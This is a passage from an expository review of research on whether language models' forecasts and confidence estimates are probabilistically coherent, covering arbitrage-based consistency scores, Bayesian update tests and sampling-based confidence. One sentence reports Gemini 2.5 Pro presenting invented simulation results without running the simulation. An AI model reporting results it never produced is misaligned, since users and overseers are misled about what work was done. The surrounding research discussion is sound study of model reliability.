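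The list doesn't include checks for reflexivity, for commutation in the condition, or for whether P(B | A) and P(not B | A) add up to 1. If a model gives 0 to both A and "A and B", the conditional check accepts any value of P(B | A), so these checks don't test the cases that distinguish Popper functions from the ratio formula.

### From forecasting questions to tuples

Paleka and colleagues started with questions whose outcomes they could look up. They took 242 questions that resolved between May and August 2024 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. GPT-4o wrote others from news articles published in July and August 2024. Most events in the news have happened, so most of these questions would have the answer "yes". To balance them, GPT-4o replaced companies or places with others. For example, it turned a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about Ford in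 the United States. A model with web access found the outcomes, with an error rate below 5%. This produced 2,621 questions, and they used 1,000 of them to measure accuracy.

A program then built tuples, the sets of related questions that a single check compares:

1. A language model rated 2,000 combinations of questions by whether anyone would want to consider them together, and the program kept the best 200 for each check. This removes oddities such as the value of SpaceX given a rise in Sri Lanka's rice production.
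2. GPT-4o wrote each combined question as an ordinary forecasting question, with its own title and detailed criteria for "yes".
3. Another model call checked the logic. For example, "at least half of the world's people will live in Asia by 2050" doesn't imply "Asia will have at least 3 billion people", because that depends on how many people there are in the world.

Having GPT-4o write out the combined questions makes them sound natural, but if it drops a detail, coherent forecasts can look incoherent. The third step reduces this risk, though it also relies on a language model. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) built similar sets with newer models. They read 150 of the approved sets and found no errors.

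### The score based on a trader's guaranteed gain

The first score treats the forecasts as opening prices in a set of markets and asks how much a trader could be sure of winning:

1. The trader moves each price to a new value. If the event happens, she gains log(new price / old price). If it doesn't, she gains log((1 − new price) / (1 − old price)). Either gain can be negative.
2. A market on a conditional question is void if the condition turns out false, and she then gains nothing from it.
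3. She chooses the new prices that make her worst possible total as large as possible. That total is the score.

Coherent forecasts score 0 because no choice of prices guarantees the bettor a gain. The score also stays finite because the prices move. If they were fixed, the bettor could repeat a winning set of bets forever.

For the conditional check, let x be P(A) × P(B | A) and y be P(A and B). The score is then

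−2 log(√(xy) + √((1 − x)(1 − y)))

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to A, 0.6 to B given A, and 0.4 to "A and B". By the multiplication rule, the first two numbers imply that the last should be 0.3. The trader does best by moving the three prices to 0.535, 0.652 and 0.348, which satisfy the rule. Her gains are as follows.

| Outcome | Market on A | Market on B given A | Market on "A and B" | Total |
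|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.0668 | 0.0826 | −0.1383 | 0.0111 |
| A without B | 0.0668 | −0.1383 | 0.0826 | 0.0111 |
| No A | −0.0715 | 0 | 0.0826 | 0.0111 |

She wins 0.011 whatever happens. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a violation, which is roughly the score for giving 0.5 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. The logarithms make the score stricter near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 for a statement and 0.01 for its negation add up to 0.9, so they also miss 1 by 0.1, but they score 0.057.

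### The score based on a noise model

The second score shows whether the misfit is larger than noise would explain. For every question, a hypothetical forecaster with a perfect simulation of the world would run it 400 times and report the share of runs in which the event happens. Her error on an event with probability p would have a standard deviation of 0.05 × √(p(1 − p)).

For the same three forecasts, the calculation runs like this:

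1. The product is 0.3 and the stated probability of "A and B" is 0.4, so the gap is 0.1.
2. Noise in P(A) contributes 0.6² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09, noise in P(B | A) contributes 0.5² × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06, and noise in P(A and B) contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. These add up to 0.39.
3. The standard deviation of the gap is 0.05 × √0.39 = 0.031, so the observed gap is 3.2 standard deviations.

The threshold is 2.58 standard deviations, which noise alone would exceed about 1% of the time. The published score leaves out the factor of 0.05 and adds 0.001 under the square root to avoid dividing by 0. On that scale, the example scores 0.160 and the threshold is 0.129.

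Paleka and colleagues chose 400 runs so that the two thresholds roughly agree. The number doesn't estimate how much any model's answers vary, so a violation could still come from a model that is noisier than the imaginary forecaster. Both scores also treat each tuple separately, whereas a linear-programming test can check all the answers together for a guaranteed profit.

### Violations and accuracy

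Paleka and colleagues tested 15 forecasters built from versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's o1. Some had to answer with only a number, others reasoned first, and none could search the web. Most answered 500 tuples of questions per check, and GPT-4o also answered 3,000 tuples about events up to 2028. These models are now old, though o1-mini was among the better reasoning models of its time.

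Paleka and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the outcomes (1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. The last two columns below give the correlation between the trader score and the Brier score across forecasters.

| Check | Violations by o1-mini, market questions | Violations by o1-mini, news questions | Violations by GPT-4o, 2028 questions | Correlation, market | Correlation, news |
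|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 58% | 52% | 49% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 53% | 37% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | 27% | 18% | 7% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | 24% | 23% | 23% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | 48% | 48% | 36% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | 65% | 57% | 46% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | 60% | 63% | 58% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | 41% | 66% | 66% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | 30% | 54% | 65% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
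| Expected evidence | 47% | 45% | 35% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

The checks for "consequence" and "and" are inequalities, which leave much more room for error than equations do. Their low rates therefore don't show that the models understand these relations better.

Over all ten checks, the trader score's correlation with the Brier score was 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. The noise score's correlation was 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both forecasting and staying consistent. They also correlated the Brier score with the models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and found 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions. The trader score therefore predicts forecasting accuracy only slightly better than MMLU does, while the noise score predicts it noticeably better.

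Individual correlations are unreliable because there are at most 15 forecasters, and some of them are the same model with different prompts. For example, the correlation for the negation check changes sign between the two sets of questions. The correlations for the two conditional checks are more convincing because they are high on both sets and with both scores.

These two checks may partly measure hedging. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question passes seven of the ten checks and fails only "but", "conditional" and "double conditional", the three with the highest correlations on news questions. "But" is Zhu and Griffiths's Z3, which changes when credences are pulled towards 0.5, and "and-or" is their Z1, which doesn't. If the weaker forecasters hedged more, they would both lose accuracy and fail these three checks. This explanation fits the market questions less well, since "but"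 has a correlation of only 0.20 there.

### Adjusting forecasts to remove violations

The trader's new prices are coherent forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues used them to correct the model's forecasts. Their ArbitrageForecaster takes a question, generates related ones, gets the original model's forecasts for all of them, and returns the trader's new price for the first question. For instance, if a model gives 0.7 to A and 0.6 to "not A", the corrected forecast for A is 0.555.

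The correction always improves the total logarithmic score across the tuple, because the improvement equals the trader's guaranteed gain. Each forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. The forecast for a single question can still get worse. If A happens, moving its probability from 0.7 to 0.555 makes the forecast for A worse, and all the improvement comes from the forecast for "not A".

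The corrected forecasts can also be incoherent, because the program corrects each question using a different set of generated questions. Repeating the correction helps, but the number of model calls grows quickly. Using all ten checks takes 49 calls per question for one round and 49⁴, or almost 6 million, for four. Paleka and colleagues therefore tried only three of the checks, with GPT-4o-mini. The next table gives average trader scores on news questions after four rounds.

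| Measure | No correction | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
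| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

Each correction reduced violations of the check it targeted. Correcting for negation nearly eliminated negation violations, but it doubled the violation score on the conditional check, raised the score on the "and" check almost sixfold, and reduced accuracy. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini gives poor estimates for the negation of a long combined question, and the correction then carries this error into the estimate for the combined question.

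Paleka and colleagues conclude that gains from correcting forecasts for one check don't reliably carry over to other checks or to accuracy. This is right for negation but slightly understates the results for expected evidence, where the correction improved the average on all ten checks and the Brier score. However, this correction adds a new related question each round, so it may help by averaging over more answers rather than by making them coherent.

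Later work with GPT-5.1 supports the averaging explanation. Yuan and colleagues gave the model web search and asked it about recent events from a forecasting benchmark. The sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation still differed from 1 by about 0.22 (root mean square). The team compared several ways to reduce this error.

| Remedy | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Replace the forecasts with the nearest coherent ones | −2.8% |
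| Average ten forecasts for the same question | −6.6% |
| Train a second model to reconcile related forecasts, using the reasoning behind them | −9.3% |
| The same, without the reasoning | −2.7% |
| The same, with the reasoning but no penalty for incoherence | −9.7% |

Averaging ten forecasts also cut the squared error on negations by 76%, so a large part of the incoherence was noise. The second model reduced incoherence by 82% to 90%, but it was just as accurate when Yuan and colleagues trained it without the penalty for incoherence. Its accuracy came mainly from having the reasoning as input, which provided a basis for changing one forecast and not the other.

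### Consistency as a stand-in for accuracy

Testing forecasters on past events is difficult because information about the outcomes can reach the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) calls this problem temporal leakage. A score that needs no outcomes avoids it, and no other kind is available for the 2028 questions until they resolve. Paleka and colleagues hope such a score will help compare forecasters over long horizons, but caution that their small selection of models may not represent future ones.

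Going by their evidence, if two similar forecasters differ greatly on the conditional checks, the more coherent one is probably more accurate. This inference is no longer safe once a developer optimises for the checks. The negation-corrected forecaster would do very well if tested only on negation and paraphrase, although its Brier score got worse. Paleka and colleagues suggest having an adversary choose new checks that it expects the forecaster to fail.

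Training for accuracy doesn't improve the score on every check. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), the researchers trained the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast events and ran the ten checks on the 2028 questions before and after. The average trader score, where lower is better, fell by 15%, and the score for "and" fell by 75%, but the score for negation rose by 46%. Someone who checked only negation would have concluded that the training had made the forecaster worse.

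Easy checks may also stop distinguishing between good forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most of the models it covers on two checks, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for outcomes that imply each other. Both checks compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed outcomes of one event, which are easier to keep consistent than answers from separate sessions. GPT-5.1 is much newer than the models Paleka and colleagues tested, but it still gave incoherent answers to separate questions, with large errors on negations.

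## Testing belief updates against Bayes' theorem

The checks on forecasts compare credences a model holds at the same time. A forecaster could pass all of them every day and still update badly on new evidence. Suppose that on Monday her credence in rain on Wednesday is 0.5, and her credence in rain given that Wednesday is windy is 0.75. On Tuesday she learns that Wednesday will be windy, and her credences change to 0.3 in rain and 0.7 in no rain. Her credences are coherent on both days, so we can see her mistake only by comparing the days. Her credence in rain should have risen to 0.75.

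Under the rule of conditionalization, a credence after learning some evidence should equal the earlier credence conditional on that evidence. Betz and Richardson tested this by training their small models on a new fact. Researchers testing large models usually put the evidence in the prompt instead, without changing the model's weights.

### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

A tester could ask for the earlier conditional credence directly, but most calculate it from other credences with Bayes' theorem, which follows from the product rule:

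P(H | E) × P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H)

The same equation holds with "not H" in place of H. Dividing one by the other removes P(E):

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)]

The left side is the odds on H after the evidence. The right side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours H, multiplied by the odds on H before the evidence.

Suppose the credence in rain is 0.2 and the barometer then falls, which happens before 80% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The prior odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 and the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, so the posterior odds are 2 and the new credence is 2/3.

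Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition: −1.39 + 2.08 = 0.69. On this scale, the falling barometer raises every credence by 2.08. On the probability scale, a credence of 0.2 rises by 0.467, but a credence of 0.8 rises by only 0.170. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) warns against ranking forecasting models by how far their probabilities move, because a model with a good first forecast has little room to improve. Adjusting for the quality of the first forecast roughly tripled the measured association between updating and final skill.

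### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger models update their credences more consistently with the theorem. They used pretrained-only models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained to follow instructions. GPT-4o wrote the test material for ten categories. Each category has at least five classes (the competing hypotheses), 20 pieces of evidence and three conversation histories, which range from closely related to the category to unrelated.

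The template they gave GPT-4o was about novelists. Its classes include Jane Austen and Charles Dickens, and one piece of evidence is "subtle irony". After the conversation history, the tester reads three token probabilities:

- Prior: the probability of "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is".
- Likelihood: the probability of "subtle irony" after "My favourite author is Jane Austen. I prefer reading".
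- Posterior: the probability of "Jane Austen" after "I prefer reading subtle irony. My favourite author is".

When a phrase has several tokens, the tester multiplies their probabilities. The tester takes each reading from a separate instance of the model. This precaution is sensible because *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports that asking chat models for likelihoods first changed the other probabilities they gave.

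For two classes c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, the two updates are

expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over 6,460 combinations of class pair, evidence and history. If a model's credences obeyed Bayes' theorem exactly, the two updates would be equal for every combination.

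This equality is Betz and Richardson's multiplication condition for two classes, with P(x) cancelled. The model doesn't change when it is given the evidence, so its credence after the evidence is also its conditional credence. The coefficient is therefore more a test of whether credences are consistent at a single time than of learning.

The next table gives the results for a smaller and a larger model from each of the five families. The gradient is the slope of the line fitted to the observed updates against the expected ones. A perfect Bayesian would have a gradient of 1.

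| Family | Parameters, billions | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
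| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Across all the models, the coefficient had a correlation of 0.906 with the logarithm of the number of parameters. It also rose with scores on all six capability benchmarks, significantly for four: BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in MATH. The evidence on training data is weaker, since it comes only from checkpoints of the Pythia models, where the coefficient tended to rise with more training, but not significantly. Size alone can't explain the differences between models, because the Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters scored almost as high as the Pythia model with 12 billion.

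### A perfect score for half an update

A correlation stays the same if every observed update is multiplied by the same positive number. A model that always moves half as far in log-odds as it should therefore has a coefficient of 1. In the rain example, its log-odds go from −1.39 to −0.35, so its credence in rain is 0.414 instead of 0.667, still below one half. A model that always moves three times as far as it should would also have a coefficient of 1, and its credence would end at 0.992.

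The gradients show that the models updated too little. In the rain example, the lowest and highest gradients in the table would give credences of 0.316 and 0.405. Imran and colleagues report this under-updating but do not settle its cause, though they found that gradients were smaller for less probable evidence.

Noise may partly explain why the gradient is below 1. Random errors in the expected updates flatten a fitted line, and the likelihood of a long phrase depends on details of wording that have little to do with the hypothesis. If all the scatter for the larger Qwen model came from such errors, the underlying gradient would be 0.482 / 0.743² = 0.87 (assuming an ordinary least-squares fit), which is much closer to 1 but still below it.

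In an earlier version of the paper, Imran and colleagues used the mean squared difference between the two updates and concluded the opposite, that larger models are less coherent. They dropped this measure because a model that gives every token the same probability has an error of 0. The objection is sound but doesn't make the earlier finding false. A model that moves half as far as it should has a squared error of 1.08 for a likelihood ratio of 8 and 4.32 for a ratio of 64. If larger models' likelihoods separate the hypotheses more sharply, their errors can grow while the correlation improves.

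The results therefore support the claim that larger pretrained models' updates match the expected ones better in direction and relative size, which is narrower than the claim that larger models are more Bayesian. In four of the five families, the gradient also moved towards 1 as model size increased. But about a quarter of the best model's updates were in the wrong direction. Reporting the gradient, and the error relative to the size of the expected updates, would prevent both the half-updating model and the uninformative one from getting a perfect score.

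On their conference poster, Imran and colleagues go further and call the results hard to reconcile with the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which merely reproduce patterns in text. The results don't support this conclusion, because a program that counted how often each author and each phrase appear in the same document, and calculated probabilities from those counts, would satisfy Bayes' theorem exactly.

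### Confidence under different kinds of evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested only the direction of two chat models' updates. Supporting evidence should raise a credence, opposing evidence should lower it, and irrelevant evidence should leave it unchanged. Like Popper, they treat conditional probability as basic.

The researchers took questions with supporting passages from two question-answering datasets and one school mathematics dataset, then altered the passages. They measured confidence using stated probabilities, token probabilities and the frequency of answers across repeated samples. The table gives average stated confidence and accuracy on science questions. The GPT-4o results are based on only 200 questions.

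| Passage | GPT-3.5: confidence | GPT-3.5: accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.851 | 0.670 | 0.925 | 0.730 |
| Original | 0.943 | 0.841 | 0.986 | 0.915 |
| Half of the original | 0.928 | 0.770 | 0.948 | 0.820 |
| Original plus conflicting sentences | 0.945 | 0.847 | 0.977 | 0.905 |
| Conflicting sentences only | 0.827 | 0.572 | 0.875 | 0.675 |
| Passage for another question | 0.714 | 0.530 | 0.861 | 0.700 |
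| Right answer reached by luck or bad reasoning | 0.835 | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.880 |

Original passages raised confidence with every model, dataset and method. Conflicting passages had no significant effect overall, although they significantly lowered GPT-4o's stated confidence. Irrelevant passages should have left stated confidence unchanged but lowered it, and the effect was smaller when the passage came from a completely different field. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by about as much as its confidence, so the irrelevant passages distracted the model and its lower confidence was appropriate.

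Kim and colleagues conclude that the models follow the rule for supporting evidence but not the other two. The problem is that they measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer can change. In their illustration, a model first answers that animal cells get energy from mitochondria, with a confidence of 0.9. After a false passage, it answers "chloroplasts", with a confidence of 0.8. These numbers are for different hypotheses, so the difference between them doesn't show how far the credence in mitochondria fell. On the mathematics questions, conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.740 to 0.931 while its accuracy fell from 0.078 to 0.023. A reader who trusted the passages would also become more confident and less accurate. A proper test would measure the credence in one fixed answer before and after the evidence.

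In a second task, every passage supported the correct answer, but some were more reliable, for instance because they came from a reputable source or described an experiment. Stated probabilities and sampled frequencies were significantly higher with the more reliable passages, but token probabilities didn't increase. Without likelihoods, none of these results can show whether the updates were the right size.

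### Updating on medical records

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, did elicit likelihoods. They used 767 patient records that include measurements such as age, blood glucose and blood pressure, together with a diabetes diagnosis. The test has four steps:

1. Split a patient's measurements at random into two groups.
2. Show the model the first group, ask whether the patient has diabetes, and take the prior from the token probabilities of "T" and "F".
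3. Reveal the second group in the same conversation and elicit the posterior in the same way.
4. Elicit how likely the second group is with and without diabetes, given the first, and calculate the posterior that Bayes' theorem requires.

They scored seven instruction-tuned models by the mean squared difference between the elicited and calculated posteriors. Llama 3.1 8B did best, with 0.06, and the other six scored between 0.11 and 0.25. The square roots of these scores, which are on the probability scale, are about 0.24 for Llama and 0.50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did worst. The abstract gives a maximum average difference of 30%, which can be right for the same model as the 0.50 because squaring gives extra weight to large gaps. That model's two posteriors would then mostly agree but be at opposite extremes for roughly a quarter of the patients.

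For every model except GPT-4o, the elicited posterior predicted the diagnosis worse than the calculated one, and even worse than the prior. This is a more serious problem than the incoherence itself. It also suggests that the gap between the two posteriors came from errors in the direct answers rather than bad likelihoods, since the posteriors calculated from those likelihoods were usually the better predictors, even though few people could say how likely a particular set of measurements is.

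That pattern doesn't always hold. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that non-Bayesian updates often led to better results on the task than applying Bayes' theorem exactly to the model's own probabilities. They infer that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world, so exact calculations from them carry the error forward.

Pal and colleagues also found that the models that updated most coherently were the most accurate and best calibrated on the diagnosis task, with rank correlations of 0.96. With seven models, that means the rankings matched except that two adjacent models swapped places. The small Llama model beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, so coherence here tracked skill at the task rather than general capability.

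### Pretrained and instruction-tuned models

Imran's pretrained models and Kim's chat models usually updated their credences in the right direction when the evidence was good. Pal's results show that more evidence can make an instruction-tuned model's answers worse. All three studies used models that are now old. Their results can't be combined into a single trend with model size because the studies elicited credences differently and scored different things.

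Instruction-tuned models may err in the opposite direction from pretrained ones. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven such models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, the results of up to 100 flips of a biased coin and read the token probability of heads for the next flip. A Bayesian who initially considers every bias equally likely and then sees 6 heads in 8 flips gives heads a probability of (6 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 0.7. The smaller models stayed too close to 0.5, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1.

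However, the models had to predict the next flip, and the best prediction is always the more likely side. A model that answers well may therefore give that side's token an extreme probability, which would be a bad measure of its credence. The diabetes test has the same weakness, since the models had to answer "T" or "F". Pal and colleagues had tried asking for probabilities directly, but the models often refused to give them.

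*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) also found that the reasoning models it tested overreacted to new data. Its test needs no likelihoods. It uses the law of total probability, which implies that a person's current credence should equal the average credence she expects to have after seeing the evidence. The models' first update seemed to overwrite most of what they had believed before.

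The order of evidence shouldn't matter either, because multiplying the likelihood ratios gives the same product in any order. In simulated trials, *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found that weak evidence presented after strong evidence sharply lowered the models' probability of convicting. Telling the models to update as a Bayesian didn't remove the dependence on order.

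A wrong posterior can also come from a correct update to a bad prior. Gupta, Corona and colleagues found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that models broadly followed Bayes' theorem on coin flips and that most deviations came from poor priors. A poor prior doesn't violate conditionalization, but a test that compares posteriors only with the truth would count it as an updating error.

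Training can considerably improve how language models update their beliefs. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend one of three flights after seeing a traveller's earlier choices. The original model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about a third of the time, which is chance level. Fine-tuning on the traveller's true choices raised agreement to 69%, and fine-tuning on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations raised it to 84%. The model apparently learned more about handling uncertainty from the assistant's reasonable guesses, including the mistaken ones, than from the correct answers.

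Written reasoning helps even more. Filbry and colleagues gave models a prior over eight invented types of protein, the probabilities of various measurements for each type, and the results of up to six experiments. Without reasoning, the models' posteriors soon diverged from the correct ones. With reasoning, recent open-weight models came close to the exact answer regardless of the number of results. This task mainly tests whether a model can apply the theorem to numbers in the prompt. Reasoning also helped in a game of twenty questions about animals, where the likelihoods came from the models themselves. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. In a version of the protein problem that was too hard to solve with a formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but reported invented results without running one. With access to Python, it ran the simulation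 and came close to the correct posterior.

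## Coherence of confidence estimated from sampled answers

When a model answers an open question such as "Where was the author born?", a tester can measure its confidence by asking it to rate its answer, or by asking the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. Matta and colleagues compared these approaches in a set of tests called C1 and concluded that current confidence estimates can't be read as coherent probabilities. This conclusion is well supported for the ratings a model gives its own answers, but for confidence estimated from repeated answers, it relies on two checks that coherent credences can fail.

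### The sampling-faithfulness assumption

Matta and colleagues distinguish a model's credence in an answer, which expresses uncertainty about the world, from how often the model produces that answer, which results from the random choice of tokens. A tester can observe only the frequencies. To use them as credences, they assume that the two distributions are the same at the temperature used in the test. They call this assumption sampling faithfulness, and note that researchers studying repeated answers usually rely on it without saying so.

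This assumption conflicts with their own definition of a rational agent, which always gives the answer it considers most likely. The person who thinks rain is 70% likely and must answer yes or no would therefore say yes every time.

Another problem is that the frequencies depend on the temperature. Keeling and Street point out that the user chooses the temperature, so it can't be part of what the model believes. They argue that the only non-arbitrary setting is the one used in training, normally 1, and that even at that setting, the link between frequencies and credences has no positive justification. Matta and colleagues used 0.5, which exaggerates the model's preferences. If a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, it gives the more likely one 84% of the time at 0.5, so the frequencies can't equal the model's credences at both settings.

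The best evidence for sampling faithfulness comes from base models, which have only been pretrained. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1 and grouped them by meaning. When base models answered without reasoning first, the share of the most common answer was close to its accuracy, whatever the model's size. Their explanation is that if a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time but that answer was right only 60% of the time, the model could reduce its training loss by giving it less often, and training tends to find such easy improvements. Calibration makes the shares reasonable to use as credences, though it doesn't prove that they are credences.

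This argument doesn't cover models that developers have trained further with rewards, and Nakkiran and colleagues found many of those overconfident. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with a probability of 70% and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls, although it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30 when asked to describe the distribution. This shows that an instruction-tuned model's answers can vary much less than the distribution it describes, and Matta and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned and reasoning models. The result doesn't refute sampling faithfulness, because choosing at random on request is a different task from being unsure about a fact.

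### Three estimators and three tests

Matta and colleagues estimated the confidence in an answer in three ways:

- **Stated probability:** After the model answers, a follow-up message asks for the probability that its guess is correct.
- **Token probability:** The model sees the question with the proposed answer and must say whether it is correct. The score is the token probability of "True".
- **Sampled share:** Each answer's score is the share of 16 answers that mean the same thing, as judged by a language model, leaving out refusals and unfinished answers.

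They call the last estimator SliCK, after a measure in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). The original SliCK measured the share of sampled answers that match the known correct answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer 16 times scores 0 on the original measure and 1 on the new one.

Leaving out refusals can also inflate the score. If a model refuses 15 times and guesses once, the guess gets a confidence of 1. This could matter in the study because some of its questions come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions described in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024). Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 75% of the SimpleQA questions.

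Three structural tests check whether the scores are coherent. In the two tests with two-step questions, the confidence in a question is the highest score among the model's answers to it.

The **normalization** test uses 1,500 SimpleQA questions. Each has exactly one correct answer, so the scores for a model's different answers should add up to 1. The deviation is how far the sum is from 1.

The test of **conjunction consistency** uses two-step questions from the *MuSiQue* dataset (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021), such as "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The first step is to identify the president, Sam Nujoma, and the second is to name his successor, Hifikepunye Pohamba. The model's confidence in the correct first answer, multiplied by its confidence in the second step when given that answer, should equal its confidence in the full question.

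**Entailment monotonicity** uses the same questions. A model should be no more confident in its answer to the full question than in its answer to the second step when the tester supplies the correct first answer, because the second step alone is easier.

### Scores near 1

The main experiment used Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model. The last row below gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

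| Measure | Stated probability | Token probability | Sampled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization deviation | 5.055 | 4.132 | 0 |
| Conjunction deviation | 0.060 | 0.268 | 0.257 |
| Calibration error | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.251 |
| Telling right from wrong answers | 0.559 | 0.596 | 0.825 |

The stated probabilities for a question added up to about 6 on average. None of them can exceed 1, so the 16 attempts must often have produced six or more different answers, with the model almost certain of each. This is plausible, because SimpleQA includes only questions that OpenAI's models got wrong at least once in four attempts. The deviation depends on both the stated probabilities and the number of different answers. Two answers with a stated probability of 1 each give a deviation of 1, and six give a deviation of 5.

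The model rates each answer after a different piece of reasoning, but the reasoning contains no new information from outside the model. This weakens the objection that the ratings are credences under different conditions and so needn't add up to 1. A user who asked the question twice could still get two incompatible answers, each rated nearly certain.

Only sums above 1 show incoherence, because a sum below 1 leaves room for answers that the model didn't give. Llama 3.2 3B has a normalization deviation of exactly 1 for stated probabilities and a calibration error of 0. Apparently, it gave every answer a probability of 0, and every answer was wrong. Those probabilities are coherent and accurate, but the test counts them as a large deviation.

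Matta and colleagues call the clustering of scores at extreme values saturation. It makes the product rule and monotonicity easy to satisfy, since 1 = 1 × 1 and 1 doesn't exceed 1. This explains why the stated probabilities had low conjunction deviation, and why saturated scores violated monotonicity at a rate of only 4.9%, compared with 31.0% for sampled shares. Token probabilities did badly on conjunctions despite being saturated, perhaps because some of them were near 0 instead of 1.

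A model that assigns 1 to everything also passes all of Betz and Richardson's Popper metrics except the complement score. Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model can pass a negation test by committing to neither a statement nor its negation. Testers therefore need at least one check that uninformative scores cannot pass. Normalization is such a check for ratings near 1.

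Sampled shares can't fail normalization, because they always add up to 1. If 8 of 16 answers are "Leeds", 5 are "York" and 3 are "Hull", the shares are 0.5, 0.3125 and 0.1875. They would still add up to 1 if the model picked cities at random. Matta and colleagues acknowledge this and include the resulting score of zero only as a baseline. Sampled shares also can't fail another of their tests, which checks whether two wordings of the same answer get the same score, because all wordings of an answer are grouped and given one score.

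In Matta and colleagues' results, the saturated scores had by far the highest calibration errors, which contradicts their claim that calibration error rewards saturation. The results also don't support their suggestion that calibration and coherence are orthogonal. If a model gives a probability of 1 to each of six incompatible answers, at most one can be right, so its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by at least 5/6. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) uses this kind of link between incoherence and calibration error to bound the error without knowing the correct answers.

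Stronger models may state more informative probabilities. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a single stated probability with an estimate of the model's belief based on many of its responses. For the best models, the stated probability achieved over 90% of the estimate's predictive performance, but for weak models it was much less informative.

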